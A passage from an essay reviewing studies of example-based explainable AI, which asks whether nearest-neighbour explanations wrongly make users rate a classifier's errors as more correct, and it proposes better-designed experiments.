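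Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), also proposes adapting the cases with an algorithm called the Altered Neighbours Method, which is meant to help when the system makes a mistake or the user lacks expertise.

### Should errors look less wrong?

The Dublin researchers mostly treat it as a benefit that people rate errors as more correct when they see explanations. Ford and Keane write that explanations partly "mitigated" people's perception of the system's errors. Kenny and colleagues say that highlighting "appropriately" calibrates people's sense of correctness on ambiguous images. They acknowledge that making errors seem less incorrect might raise ethical concerns, but think these arise mainly because some images could plausibly have several labels. Their example is a photograph of a pot pie decorated with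 lemons, which the network labelled "lemon". The box and the neighbour draw the user's attention to the lemons, and the user then rates the label as more correct.

This is a good defence in the pot pie case. The photograph contains two things but the dataset allows only one label, so a user who sees which part of the photograph the network relied on has a better reason to accept its answer.

But that defence doesn't apply to the digits. A carelessly written 6 is still a 6, and participants rated whether the network's label was correct. The right rating for an error was therefore 1, and the neighbours moved the average away from it. Participants may have been rating how understandable the mistake was, since misreading a rounded 6 that resembles several zeros in the training data is more forgivable than reading a clear 7 as a 0. To test this, a study would have to ask separately whether each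 wrong answer was correct and whether it was understandable, and see which rating the neighbours raised.

Dodge takes a less favourable view. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations by example, like explanations by rules, seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Neither kind improved their performance compared with no explanation. Dodge concludes that the examples had essentially no effect except to mislead. He also notes that case-based explanation came out worst when Binns and colleagues compared four kinds of written explanation for decisions about people, and that his own team got the same result with a real model. Some of his participants thought the number of identical past cases was too small to justify a decision about a defendant. Both studies measured how fair people thought a decision was, though, and people may dislike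 an explanation that is accurate.

Research on other kinds of explanation gives more reason for caution. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations can make people rely more on a system even when it is wrong. In one study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

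Some evidence also favours examples. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified tabular data and short texts. Only explanations by example improved overall performance on both tasks. The control group had no AI advice, so some of the gain may have come from the advice rather than the examples. But people who got the advice with highlighted features did worse than people who got it with examples, which suggests that the examples helped. The models were a random forest and a simple text classifier, so the experiment did not test a twin of a neural network.

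A shift of 0.2 points is probably harmless for users who can check the answer, as with ordinary digits, and the neighbours may teach them something about the network. The concern is greater for users who can't check, like most people faced with a Kannada digit, a medical scan or a credit score. No published study has measured whether a twin's neighbours make those users more likely to accept an error than the prediction alone would, so for now designers should assume that the neighbours might.

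### What the studies did not measure

None of the twin studies asked people to predict what the network would do, though such predictions are the natural test of the functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues defend. Participants would see some queries with their neighbours, then get a new input and say which class the network will choose, or whether its prediction will change if they alter one feature. Rating a misread 6 at 1.82 instead of 1.62 doesn't show whether a person has learned which sixes the network will misread next.

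The studies also don't show whether the feature weights matter to people. The digit studies compared neighbours with unrelated images, which differ from neighbours in both class and appearance. A random training image from the predicted class, or a neighbour from unweighted k-NN, might have raised the ratings of errors just as much. If people respond to all three alike, COLE's gains in fidelity make no difference to them, at least on this task.

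A better study would show one group only the prediction and three other groups the prediction with, respectively, a random case from the same class, an unweighted neighbour, and the twin's neighbour. It would also have to count responses to correct and incorrect predictions separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends after three studies with other kinds of support. In one, showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

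Users' overall accuracy can rise even when they accept more of the network's errors. Suppose a network is right on 90 cases out of 100. Without neighbours, users accept 80% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones, so they judge 72 + 7 = 79 cases correctly. With neighbours, they accept 90% and 50%, so they judge 81 + 5 = 86 correctly. That is a gain of seven cases, but users now accept five errors instead of three. In a bank or a hospital, the two extra errors could outweigh the gain.

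The studies of non-experts are less prone to this mistake because they report errors separately, but they show participants far more errors than a working system would make. Errors made up 43% of the items in the 2022 Kannada study, 50% in the 2025 one and 75% in the ImageNet study. People who see errors this often may look more carefully than people who see one in twenty-five items, so the studies could overstate how often people would catch errors in practice.

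All of these studies used images and paid volunteers recruited online, who had nothing at stake in the answers. The house buyer and the farmer with a grass forecast would be in a different position. They would compare named features such as floor area or rainfall, judge a number instead of a class, and be affected by the result.
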